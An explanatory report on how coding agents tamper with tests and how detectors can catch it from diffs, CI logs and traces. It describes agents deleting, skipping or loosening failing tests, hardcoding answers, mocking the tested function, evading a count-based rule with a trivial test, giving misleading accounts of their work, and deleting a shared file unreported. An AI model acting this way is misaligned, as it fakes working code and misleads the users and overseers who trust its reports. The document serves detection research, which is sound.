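# Detecting test tampering by coding agents from repository changes and tool-call logs

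## What test tampering is and what records a coding agent leaves

Test tampering means changing a program's tests, or whatever runs and scores them, so that work passes without doing what the user asked. Human programmers can do this too, but the subject has grown because of coding agents. These are language models that work on a software task in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands. A coding agent can usually edit the tests as freely as the code, and it is often told to make the tests pass. Test tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend.

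### A failing test and five ways to silence it

A test is a short piece of code that runs another piece of code and checks the result. Suppose an online shop has a function called `parse_price`, which turns the text of a price into a number, and a test for it:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.split(",")[0])

def test_thousands_separator():
    assert parse_price("1,299.00") == 1299.00
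```

The function keeps only the text before the first comma, so `parse_price("1,299.00")` returns 1.0. The line that begins with `assert` is the assertion, which states what must be true for the test to pass. This one requires 1299.00, so the test fails, correctly exposing a bug that would make the shop sell a laptop for one dollar.

The shop keeps its code and tests in a repository, a folder that also stores every earlier version. Each saved version is a commit, and a diff lists the lines added and removed between two versions. Like many teams, the shop's developers use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every change sent to the shared repository.

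A developer now hands the failing test to a coding agent. The agent opens the test file and the function, runs the tests, edits something and runs them again. Each action of this sort is a tool call. The ordered record of the session is its trace: messages, tool calls, their outputs and, where the operator keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. At least five edits will get rid of the failure:

- fix the code, by removing the commas before converting the text to a number;
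- change the expected value in the assertion from 1299.00 to 1.0;
- loosen the assertion, say to `parse_price("1,299.00") > 0`;
- skip the test, which leaves a disabled test, one still in the code but marked, or commented out, so that it does not run;
- delete the test.

After any of these the test run reports no failures. Only the repaired function charges the customer the right price.

If the shop were instead moving to Germany, and the task said that the comma is now a decimal separator, a price that used to arrive as "1,299.00" would arrive as "1.299,00". The old test would then be an obsolete test, meaning one that checks behaviour the developers have deliberately changed. An agent that deleted or rewrote it would be doing its job, even though the removed lines in its diff might be identical to those in a tampering agent's diff.

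### Why a passing test carries so much weight

Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Tests supply that score without a human having to read the code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models produces such tasks in bulk. An automated pipeline takes a change that a real project accepted and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It restores the repository to its state before the fix, then confirms that the new tests fail on this faulty version and pass once the fix is applied. The model in training gets the faulty version and a description of the problem, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

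A reward of this kind depends only on the final state of the repository, so it is the same for a repair and a trick that produces the same result, and training reinforces both. NIST, the US standards agency, says more generally that models converge on unintended solutions that score well unless developers design training tasks carefully. After the Qwen Team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that reviews the agent's behaviour during the run, the share of tasks that its model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The share that it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

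When an agent works for a user, passing tests also serve as evidence that its work is correct. A developer who delegates ten tasks in a morning will not read every line of the resulting code, and many teams require a CI pass before merging a change. The developer is then relying on a check that the agent could edit.

### Weaker, and without permission

An edit to the tests, or to what runs them, counts as tampering when it weakens the check and nobody asked for that.

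An edit makes a test weaker if some faulty program that failed before the edit passes after it. The broken `parse_price` is such a program for each of the four bad edits. Changing the expected value to 1.0 leaves the test as strict as before, but it now checks for the wrong answer and would reject a correct function. This edit still counts as weakening because it lets through a fault that the old test caught. If engineers have no faulty program to try, they can plant small faults in the code and count how many the tests catch. The share caught is the mutation score, and a drop in it after an edit to the tests is a sign of weakening.

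Permission comes from people, through the task description, a later message or the project's written rules. It can be implicit. For example, a request to remove the gift-card feature also covers removing its tests. In many real cases it is hard to decide how far implicit permission extends, and competent developers will disagree about some of them.

Neither condition depends on intent. An agent that weakens a test because it misread the task does the shop the same damage as one that planned to, and the available records show intent less well than anything else. The two conditions also require different evidence. Software can measure a weakening from the code alone, but permission depends on what someone wrote to the agent, so a detector that reads only code can't distinguish the two versions of the `parse_price` story.

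Two other kinds of cheating sit close to test tampering. One is hardcoding, where the agent leaves the tests alone and writes code that recognises them:

```python
if text == "1,299.00":
    return 1299.00
```

An agent that hard-codes the expected answers leaves the test intact but fakes the function. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also distinguishes this from exploiting the tests themselves, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark that allows both. The usual remedy for hard-coding is a set of held-out tests, which the agent cannot see or edit and which someone runs after it has finished. A held-out test on "2,450.00" would expose the fake function. It would also expose a broken function behind a tampered test, but it would not show which method the agent used.

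The other behaviour similar to test tampering is solution lookup. NIST gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix past faults in open-source libraries. The libraries' maintainers have already fixed those faults, so an agent can fetch a newer version and copy the answer. The tests and code are both sound. This is cheating only because it defeats the purpose of the exercise, and most developers would call it sensible in ordinary work.

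These behaviours differ in how common they are and how well they work. The Qwen Team used an automated review to search the traces of one model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. The review looked for behaviour that could lead to hacking, so not every case is a proven cheat. Overfitting to the visible tests, which includes hardcoding, appeared in 30.0% of runs. Tampering with the tests' standard of correctness appeared in 3.7%, and tampering with the system that runs and scores them in 8.3%. The agent retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of runs and looked up an external fix in 7.0%.

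Runs with a retrieved solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Runs with tampered tests passed only 47.3% of the time, and runs with tampered scoring machinery 41.5%. These are only weak correlations. A plausible explanation is that agents tamper with tests when they are already stuck. If so, tampering attempts often occur in failed runs, and a detector that examines only successful runs will miss many of them.

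### Benchmarks and working repositories

On a benchmark, the organisers own the tests, and the task almost never involves changing them, so any edit to them is suspect. A detector can compare the test files before and after the run and flag every difference. The organisers can also make tampering pointless by scoring the work with a clean copy of the tests.

In a working repository, the same rule would flag much legitimate work. Developers add tests for new features, edit tests when they rename the functions those tests call, and disable flaky tests, which waste time by failing at random on unchanged code. There is often no separate clean copy of the tests to use instead, and keeping the tests current is part of the agent's job. A detector's success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in a company's repository.

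### The records

Six kinds of record can help to tell the cases apart.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | Every line that differs between start and finish, such as 1299.00 replaced by 1.0 | Why the line changed; edits that the agent made and then undid; changes outside the repository |
| Commit history | Who changed a test before, when, and with what explanation | Steps between commits; whether the explanation is true, since the agent may have written it |
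| CI logs | Which tests ran, passed, failed or did not run, on a machine separate from the agent's | Whether a passing test still checks anything; a deleted test, unless someone compares the log with an older one |
| Tool calls and outputs | What the agent read, ran and edited, in order, including temporary edits | The reason for an action; everything that a script did after the agent started it |
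| Written reasoning | Sometimes an open plan to get round the test | Much of anything when it is silent on the point |
| Final report | What the agent told the user, for comparison with the diff | Whether the account is complete or true |

The diff is the easiest of these to get, because every repository produces it. The trace exists only if the agent's operator logs it, and some operators do not keep the written reasoning. But the trace usually contains the user's request, which is the best evidence of what the user permitted. In the shop's case, one sentence about decimal commas settles whether the change was permitted, which the diff does not show.

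Agents write their own reasoning and final reports, and the evidence on how far to trust these is mixed. Thaman, in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and found an explicit rationale in the reasoning of 72% of the reward-hacking episodes. The reasoning is therefore useful, but a detector that relied on it alone would find no explicit rationale in the other 28%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the models it tested often cheated without reasoning about it in writing, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

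A false report can mislead even the person who checks the detector. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's account was so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. Only by comparing the account with the code did peralice find that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in the code, and that the difference was material.

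### How to score a detector

A detector is anything that flags possible tampering. It can be as simple as a rule that flags every diff with a removed assertion. A judge is a detector that consists of a language model prompted to read a diff or a trace. Studies of detectors report a handful of standard measures:

- The true-positive rate is the share of tampering cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.
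- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are tampering.
- AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random tampering case above a random innocent one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that involve tampering. The same detector will have higher precision where agents tamper often than where they rarely do.

### How often current models cheat

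In early December 2026, journalists reported a marked improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The primary source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for more of the models and adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

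| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

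The spread in results is too wide to be noise, and the fall from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is like-for-like because both models belong to the same family. The order of models with similar results means less, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Faisal explains that the benchmark counts tampering with the scorer together with reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary, so its figures are not rates of test tampering. In one scenario that involved no test, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark's items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge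 how closely the scenarios resemble everyday coding.

The same models cheated more often in other tests. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment built to tempt the model into a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative and the product of a couple of days' work. They are still a reason to treat a low cheating rate on a benchmark as a lower bound on how often the model cheats elsewhere.

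Results from earlier in 2026 show that a model's cheating rank carries over poorly from one test to another. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* covered software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. The same model was unremarkable on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, for which The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates over 475 runs per model: 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4, and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest of the five models listed. Rates on Thaman's benchmark ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 line.

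An agent's instructions and the behaviour of other agents also affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. The rate for a single agent may therefore not apply when many agents work on one repository and can read each other's commits.

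Evidence of test tampering in everyday use comes mostly from complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public reports of misbehaving agents and classifies them with a language model. Of 3,607 incidents, 217 are labelled as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and the 1.2% is a share of complaints rather than sessions, so it cannot serve as a base rate. It probably also understates tampering's share of agents' misbehaviour, because users cannot report weakened tests they never notice.

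## Deleted and disabled tests

Deleting the test and skipping it are the easiest to find of the four bad edits to `test_thousands_separator`. Software can detect that a test has stopped running without analyzing what it checks, but it is harder to determine whether the change is tampering.

### How to find a missing test

The simplest detector searches a diff for removed lines that define a test. It raises a false alarm whenever someone moves a test to another file, and it misses a test that stays in place under a new skip marker. A more careful detector compares the whole repository before and after the change, in four steps:

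1. Find the test files in both versions, usually by their names or folders.
2. Parse each file, which turns its text into a tree of classes and functions, and list the tests. A Java test normally carries the annotation `@Test`. In Python, the test runner pytest looks for functions whose names begin with `test`.
3. Pair the old tests with the new ones, first by name and location and then by content, so that a test with a new name still finds its partner.
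4. Sort the remainder. An old test without a partner has gone, unless it turns up inside a comment. A test with a partner may have gained a skip marker, or lost the annotation or name that made it a test.

Most of the difficulty is in pairing tests across versions, because a test that has been renamed or moved can look deleted. *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications* (Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha) searched 449,592 commits from seven open-source Java projects and found 32,871 tests that existed before a commit but not after it. RefactoringMiner, a tool that compares two versions of code to recognise methods that developers have renamed, moved or merged, showed that 5,230 of these tests still existed under another name or in another place. Two of the researchers spent about six weeks reading the other 27,641 and found 3,210 more that still existed.

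Of the apparent deletions, 8,440 (26%) were not deletions, and the standard tool caught only 62% of these. Many of the tests it missed had changed in two ways at once, such as being both moved to another class and renamed. The researchers checked 200 of the tool's matches, and all were correct. Still, if a detector had relied on the tool, 12% of the tests the detector reported as deleted would not have been deleted.

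In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues give the most detailed method for identifying disabled tests. Their tool recognises four ways to disable a Java test: adding the annotation `@Ignore`, switching the test off with a parameter of `@Test`, removing `@Test`, and commenting the test out. Removal is hard to detect because test files also contain many helper functions that never had the annotation. The tool therefore counts a function without `@Test` as a disabled test only if the same function was an active test in an earlier or later version. To find commented-out tests, it looks for the text `@Test`, reads on to the next opening brace, uses a parser to check that the text in between is a valid method heading, and then looks for the matching closing brace.

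All 168 commented-out tests that the tool found were real, and 97% of a sample of 584 reported changes were correct. Some of the errors came from projects that switched test frameworks. One framework lets developers put `@Test on a whole class and another requires it on each method, so the switch looks like someone disabling the class. Nobody knows what share of disabled tests the tool misses, because there is no complete list to compare its results with. It misses comments that mix code with prose, and it does not look for tests with only the assertions commented out.

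In Python, renaming a test can have the same effect as removing the annotation. If an agent renames `test_thousands_separator` to `check_thousands_separator`, pytest stops running it, even though its body is unchanged. A detector that treats all renames as harmless would miss this, so it also has to check that pytest would still recognize the new name as a test.

### A rule that needs only the build log

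CI logs offer a cheaper route, because they already contain counts of the tests that ran. Vassallo, Proksch and colleagues, in *Automated Reporting of Anti-Patterns and Decay in Continuous Integration*, used them to build CI-Odor, a tool that reports bad habits in a team's use of CI. One of these habits is getting rid of a failing test instead of fixing the cause. For each test suite, meaning a group of related tests, the tool reads how many tests ran, failed and were skips, and compares the numbers with those from the previous build on the same branch. It reports a problem when

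(ΔBreaks < 0) ∧ (ΔRuns < 0 ∨ ΔSkipped > 0)

where Δ is the change since the previous build and "Breaks" is the number of failing tests. In words, fewer tests fail, and either fewer tests run or more are on the skip list.

Suppose the shop's price suite has 12 tests, one of which fails. If the agent repairs `parse_price`, the next log shows 12 tests run and no failures. The first condition holds but the second does not, so the rule does not fire. If the agent deletes the failing test, the log shows 11 tests run, and the rule fires. It also fires if the agent skips the test, because the number of skipped tests goes from zero to one.

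The rule uses test totals rather than names, so an agent can easily evade it by deleting the failing test and adding a trivial new one, which leaves the total at 12. The rule can also flag honest work. A developer who repairs the function and deletes an unrelated, obsolete test from the same suite before the next build produces the same numbers as tampering would. If the log lists each test by name, a detector can avoid both mistakes by tracking the failing test itself.

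Vassallo and colleagues ran the tool on 18,474 builds of 36 Java projects from January to mid-August 2018. The rule fired in 56 builds (0.3%) across 15 projects, and never in more than 2.5% of a project's builds. Failures were common, with 3,423 incidents of a broken release branch in the same logs, but failing tests rarely disappeared. The researchers evaluated the reports by surveying developers, which does not tell us how many of the 56 alarms were justified. The developers took the disappearance of failing tests more seriously than slow builds or late merging, and 53% of the 45 who answered wanted it to fail the build.

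Before building the tool, Vassallo and colleagues asked 124 developers about the rule. Several objected that there are good reasons to remove a test, such as the removal of a feature. The researchers replied that the rule would not flag these cases. If a developer removes the feature and its test together, there is no failing test in the previous build. If the developer removes the feature first, the next build does not compile, so no tests run and the log contains no test failure that could later disappear. Whether the researchers are right depends on how developers actually delete tests.

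### Why developers delete tests

After discarding moved and renamed tests, Bhatta and colleagues had 24,431 confirmed deletions, which they call the DelTest dataset. The deletions occurred in 2,125 commits, or 0.47% of the total. One project, Google's compatibility test suite for Android, dominates that figure because it supplied 89% of all commits and 70% of the deleted tests. In the other six projects, developers deleted tests in 737 of 47,860 commits (1.5%). Most deletion commits removed only one or two tests, but a few removed hundreds, and 83% of the deleted tests were deleted along with their whole class.

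The Android suite contains only test code, so the researchers studied why developers deleted tests in the other six projects, which had 7,326 deleted tests. They counted a test as obsolete if it called production code (the program being tested) that developers had removed, or if it no longer compiled. They ran the other deleted tests on the version just before the deletion.

| State of the test when developers deleted it | Tests | Share |
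|---|---|---|
| Obsolete, production code removed in the same commit | 4,164 | 57% |
| Obsolete, production code removed in an earlier commit | 2,530 | 35% |
| Passing | 518 | 7% |
| Failing | 114 | 1.6% |

Obsolete tests make up 91.4% of the total. The 114 failing tests all came from one project, joda-time, whose developers had written them as placeholders that fail on purpose.

A detector that flagged every deleted test in the six projects would have raised 7,326 alarms, not counting those for moved and renamed tests. If it ignored tests whose production code was deleted in the same commit, it would have raised 3,162 alarms, 80% of them for tests whose production code had been deleted in an earlier commit. If it ignored those too, it would have flagged 632 tests in at most 115 commits, or about one commit in 400. If it also required the test to have been failing just before its deletion,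 it would have flagged four commits, all in joda-time.

Encouragingly for anyone designing a detector, the study found no case, in project histories of 14 to 20 years, in which developers deleted a real failing test while the code it called still existed. But these commits come from the main branches of established projects, which failing tests seldom reach. A test that a developer broke and deleted in the same commit would also be missing from the bottom row of the table, because it passed on the version before that commit and would count as passing.

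Deleting 103 of the 518 passing tests reduced code coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. Nearly all of these 103 tests were in one project, PMD. The researchers could measure mutation scores for 369 tests, and the score fell for 66 of them, with a median loss of 12%. They found no replacement tests in the same commits. They also ran the 103 tests three times each and found that flakiness did not explain the deletions. Human developers therefore sometimes weaken a test suite without an obvious reason, so a lower mutation score after a deletion is not enough to show bad faith.

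In *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution* (2012), Pinto, Sinha and Orso studied the same six projects but ran each old test on the new version of the program. Among the tests that failed, developers had deleted 1,594 and repaired 1,121. Of the deleted tests, 1,482 failed because a class or method they used no longer existed. The other 112 could run but failed. The researchers examined 30 of these at random and found that all 30 were obsolete.

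One of them came from JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts. An old version rejected years before 1900, and a test confirmed that it did. The next version accepted such years, so the test failed and the developers removed it. As with the shop's move to decimal commas, the function still exists but its correct behaviour has changed. Finding no improper deletions in thirty cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in ten, so some of the other 82 deletions may have been improper.

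DelTest shows that developers removed 38% of obsolete tests in a later commit than the production code, typically a day later and at most 31 days later. This does not refute the CI-Odor defence, which allows for a first commit that does not compile. Deletions of the JFreeChart type are a bigger problem, because the test compiles and fails, and if it is removed one build later, the rule flags honest work. Pinto and colleagues compared releases, which are often months apart, so their data cannot show how often this happens.

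The defence is also weaker in languages such as Python, where nothing checks that a function exists until the program tries to use it. If a developer removes `parse_price` on Monday and its test on Tuesday, the test can fail in Monday's log and be missing from Tuesday's. This honest removal then looks the same as the habit that CI-Odor was built to catch.

A detector can also use Pinto and colleagues' research procedure, restoring a deleted test and running it on the new code. If the test passes, the deletion did not hide a current failure, though the project has lost some protection against future ones. If it fails because it needs a function that no longer exists, it is probably obsolete, provided that the user wanted the function removed. If it runs and its assertion fails, either the code is wrong or its intended behavior has changed, and the detector needs the user's request to distinguish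 the two.

### Disabled tests have a worse record

Developers are much more willing to disable a failing test than to delete one. Kim and colleagues followed 15 large Java systems from January 2015 to January 2020 and found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or test class. Developers made these changes 19% more often than they renamed tests or made similar routine edits to test code.

The researchers tracked 3,017 disabled tests to the end of the period. Developers had re-enabled 30% of them and deleted 28%, while 41% were still disabled, typically for about two years. The median time before a test was re-enabled was 39 days. Some re-enabled tests failed again and developers disabled them a second time, so re-enabling did not always mean that a test had been repaired.

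The researchers read the code, commit messages and bug reports for a sample of disabled tests to learn why developers had disabled them. In about 41% of cases, the developer was hiding a test failure. In most of these a bug fix was under way, and in many others the test was flaky. In a few, the developers had decided not to fix the problem. Another 24% were disabled as a precaution while someone built, replaced or reorganised a feature. About 12% were tests that developers meant to run by hand because they were slow or needed a password or a database. The rest included problems with outside libraries, awkward test design, obsolete tests, four tests disabled by accident, and 32 cases with no stated reason.

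Failure is therefore stronger evidence of tampering when a test is deleted than when it is disabled. Apart from placeholders, almost none of the deleted tests in DelTest were failing. Kim and colleagues found that failure was the most common reason for disabling a test, so a rule that flags tests "skipped while failing" will also flag many ordinary changes by human developers.

A developer who skips a failing test usually knows about the bug and has chosen to leave it unfixed for a while. A coding agent told to make the test pass has no authority to make that choice, and if it skips the test and reports success, the user doesn't know there is a decision to review.

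Honest developers don't always explain why they disable a test, so a missing explanation is weak evidence of tampering. Of the 141 sampled tests that were still disabled, 22% had no record in the project's issue tracker, 68% had stayed disabled even though the related issue had been resolved, and only 10% were waiting on an open issue. A written reason is also weak evidence of innocence, because an agent can easily produce a plausible comment. A link to an open issue that a person filed before the agent started is more useful, because the agent could not have written that issue.

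### Agents delete fewer tests than people do

The studies discussed so far all describe people working before coding agents were common. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is the first large comparison of agents and people within the same projects. It covers 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that a project reviews before accepting) merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had left traces, such as a branch name or a co-author line, in 18,375 of them, and the researchers treated the other 95,759 as human work.

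Comparing within projects matters because agents were more active in projects that test less. Across the whole collection, 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human pull requests changed test code. Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio below 1 means that agents did it less often.

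| Tests concerned | Adding a test | Modifying a test | Deleting a test | Share deleting a test, human and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change only tests | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 8.1% and 4.6% |
| Tests that call production code changed in the same pull request | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 4.6% and 3.7% |
| Other tests in pull requests that also change production code | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 7.2% and 4.6% |

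The first three columns of figures are odds ratios, and the last gives predicted rates for a typical repository. On average, agents added tests more often than people in every setting, and modified and deleted them less often. But repositories varied a lot, and the researchers estimate that agents delete tests more often than people in between 8% and 30% of them, depending on the setting.

When agents modified an existing test, they added at least one assertion in 23.5% of cases, compared with 19.6% for people. Agents and people removed at least one assertion about equally often, in 14.0% and 13.9% of cases. These counts are crude because a rewritten assertion counts as one removed and one added. Milanese and colleagues also found that 458 modified tests in agent-supported pull requests (0.79%) and 1,658 in human ones (0.49%) lost every explicit check. Such tests can fail only if the code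 crashes.

That difference does not prove that agents weaken tests more, because the losses were concentrated in a few projects. A statistical model that accounted for this concentration estimated the opposite effect, with an odds ratio of 0.008 for a typical repository. The researchers declined to draw a conclusion from either figure. Some of the changes may only have moved a test's checks into a helper function.

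The study covers only merged pull requests, which is a larger limitation for research on tampering. It therefore omits cases where a reviewer noticed that an agent had deleted a failing test and rejected the work, as well as deletions the agent reversed during its session. The study also does not count disabled tests separately, though an agent that avoids deleting tests may disable them instead.

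### Is a deletion by an agent more suspicious?

If agents delete tests for innocent reasons less often than humans do, a deletion by an agent should be stronger evidence of tampering, but only modestly. Among pull requests that change both tests and production code, about 72 in 1,000 human ones and 46 in 1,000 agent-supported ones delete a test that does not call the changed code. If, purely for illustration, 5 in 1,000 of each group delete such a test to hide a failure, these would make up 7% of the human pull requests with such a deletion and 11% of the agent-supported ones. A check that flagged every agent-supported pull request with such a deletion would then be wrong almost nine times in ten.

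The argument also assumes that a reluctance to delete affects honest agents more than cheating ones. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares five leading models' fixes on SWE-bench Verified with those of the human developers. On an average task that all five models solved, each model left in place between 28% and 35% of the lines that the developer had deleted. In 29% of all passing fixes, the model kept the old code and added a condition that bypassed it.

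The models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the deleted lines, so they were not just failing to find the right place. Ebrahimi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 200 tasks that require only deletion. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% of them and the weakest on 18%. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to remove, it failed almost one in five tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added code of its own.

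This is only indirect evidence about tests, because the comparison on SWE-bench left out test files. If agents also avoid deleting tests, they probably do so whatever their reason for wanting a test gone. An agent that would rather put a condition around old code than delete it might treat a failing test the same way, for example by adding a marker that skips it on certain machines. Tampering by deletion would then be rare too, so the rarity of deletions would not make them more suspicious.

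In the pull requests, the gap between agents and people was smallest for tests that call changed production code, where the change often forces a deletion. It was widest in pull requests that changed only tests, where deletion is more often optional. Agents seem to make the necessary deletions and skip much of the optional tidying. A deletion by an agent with no matching change in the production code is therefore a little more unusual than the same deletion by a person, which gives some support for examining it more closely.

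Even this advantage may not last. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,800 deletion examples to a small model's training data, its tendency to avoid deletion fell by 13.9 percentage points. Developers of larger models could do the same, and most maintainers would welcome it. A detector that treats deletion as unusual for an agent would then need new figures for each generation of models.

### The rules applied to `parse_price`

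Of the 12 tests in the price suite, only `test_thousands_separator` fails. The table shows what each check would report after one session with the agent. The last column gives the result of running the original test on the new code.

| What the agent did | Search for missing tests | Search for skip markers | CI-Odor's rule | Original test on the new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the function | No flag | No flag | No flag | Passes |
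| Repaired the function and renamed the test | No flag, if the pairing works | No flag | No flag | Passes |
| Skipped the test | No flag | Flag | Flag | Fails |
| Deleted the test | Flag | No flag | Flag | Fails |
| Deleted the test and added a trivial one | Flag | No flag | No flag | Fails |
| Switched the function to decimal commas, as asked, and deleted the old test | Flag | No flag | Flag | Fails |
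| Changed the expected value to 1.0 | No flag | No flag | No flag | Fails |
| Loosened the assertion to `> 0` | No flag | No flag | No flag | Fails |

The agent that followed instructions gets the same four results as the one that just deleted the test. Checking whether the production code still exists doesn't distinguish them, because `parse_price` exists in both cases. A careful agent would probably have replaced the old test with one for "1.299,00". This would keep the total at 12 and satisfy CI-Odor, but so would a trivial test. To tell a real replacement from a token one, a detector has to examine what the new test checks.

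The same is true of the last two edits. Both leave a test that has the original name and location, runs and passes, so searching for missing tests or counting skipped ones will not find them. Running the original test exposes these edits, but in a working repository that test will also fail whenever someone deliberately changes the behaviour it covers.

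## Weakened assertions and changed expected values

To find an edit that changes only what `test_thousands_separator` checks, a detector has to compare the old and new assertions, or run the old and new tests on different versions of the code.

### Seven ways to check less

The broken `parse_price` returns 1.0 for "1,299.00". Each of these edits makes the test pass anyway:

| Edit | The test afterwards |
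|---|---|
| Looser comparison | `assert parse_price("1,299.00") > 0` |
| Wider tolerance | `assert abs(parse_price("1,299.00") - 1299.00) < 2000` |
| Expected value copied from the output | `assert parse_price("1,299.00") == 1.0` |
| Regenerated snapshot | No change to the test's code, but the stored product page now shows $1.00 |
| Caught exception | The old assertion inside a `try` block, followed by `except AssertionError: pass` |
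| Added condition | `if price > 1000: assert price == 1299.00` |
| Mock | The old assertion, after the line `parse_price = Mock(return_value=1299.00)` |

A snapshot is a stored copy of a program's output, which a test compares with fresh output. One command usually rewrites all of a project's snapshots. Developers run it after a deliberate redesign, but it saves the program's current output even if that output is wrong, such as an incorrect price. Snapshots are often data files, so a detector that reads only code will miss changes to them.

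A failed assertion raises an exception, and the test runner reports a failure when that exception reaches it. Code that catches the exception hides the failure unless it then explicitly fails the test.

A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service. Developers use mocks to keep tests fast and repeatable. In the last row, however, the mock replaces the function the test is meant to check, so the assertion only confirms that the mock returns 1299.00.

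### Ranking assertions by strength

One assertion is at least as strong as another if every result that passes it would also pass the other. If `x` is the result of `parse_price("1,299.00")`, these run from strongest to weakest:

1. `x == 1299.00`
2. `abs(x - 1299.00) < 0.01`
3. `x > 0`
4. `x is not None`
5. no assertion

Assertion strength is only a partial order, because some assertions are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. For example, no number passes both `x == 1299.00` and `x == 1.0`. A check that `x` is a decimal number and the check `x > 0` also can't be ranked, because −5.0 passes only the first and the whole number 5 passes only the second.

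A detector can use the ranking as follows:

1. Parse both versions of the test file into syntax trees and pair the old tests with the new ones.
2. Within each pair, match the assertions that check the same expression, here `parse_price("1,299.00")`.
3. Compare the operators and expected values. The tree labels `==` and `>` differently, so the detector can look up whether the change is a step down.
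4. Flag steps down, missing assertions and changed expected values, along with any new `try` block, condition or mock that affects a surviving assertion.

A simple comparison of assertions raises false alarms when developers move checks into a helper method. If the test now calls `check_price("1,299.00", 1299.00)` and the assertion is inside `check_price`, the comparison reports a missing assertion. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) treats any method as a helper if it contains an assertion or calls another helper. A detector that follows helpers this way also catches an agent that loosens `check_price` itself, which weakens every test that calls it.

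Other edits weaken a test without changing the assertion's operator or expected value. For example, an agent could change the input so that the test reads `parse_price("1299.00") == 1299.00`. The broken function passes because the input has no comma to mishandle, and the test no longer covers thousands separators.

### Weak assertions and mocks in agents' tests

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, applied a scale of this kind to 86,156 changed test files from 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. They classed 80.2% of the changes as weak, meaning that the change had no assertion or checked only that a result existed, that something was true or false, that the program had called a mock, or that the output matched a snapshot. Strong changes compared values, checked errors, types or contents, or combined several such checks.

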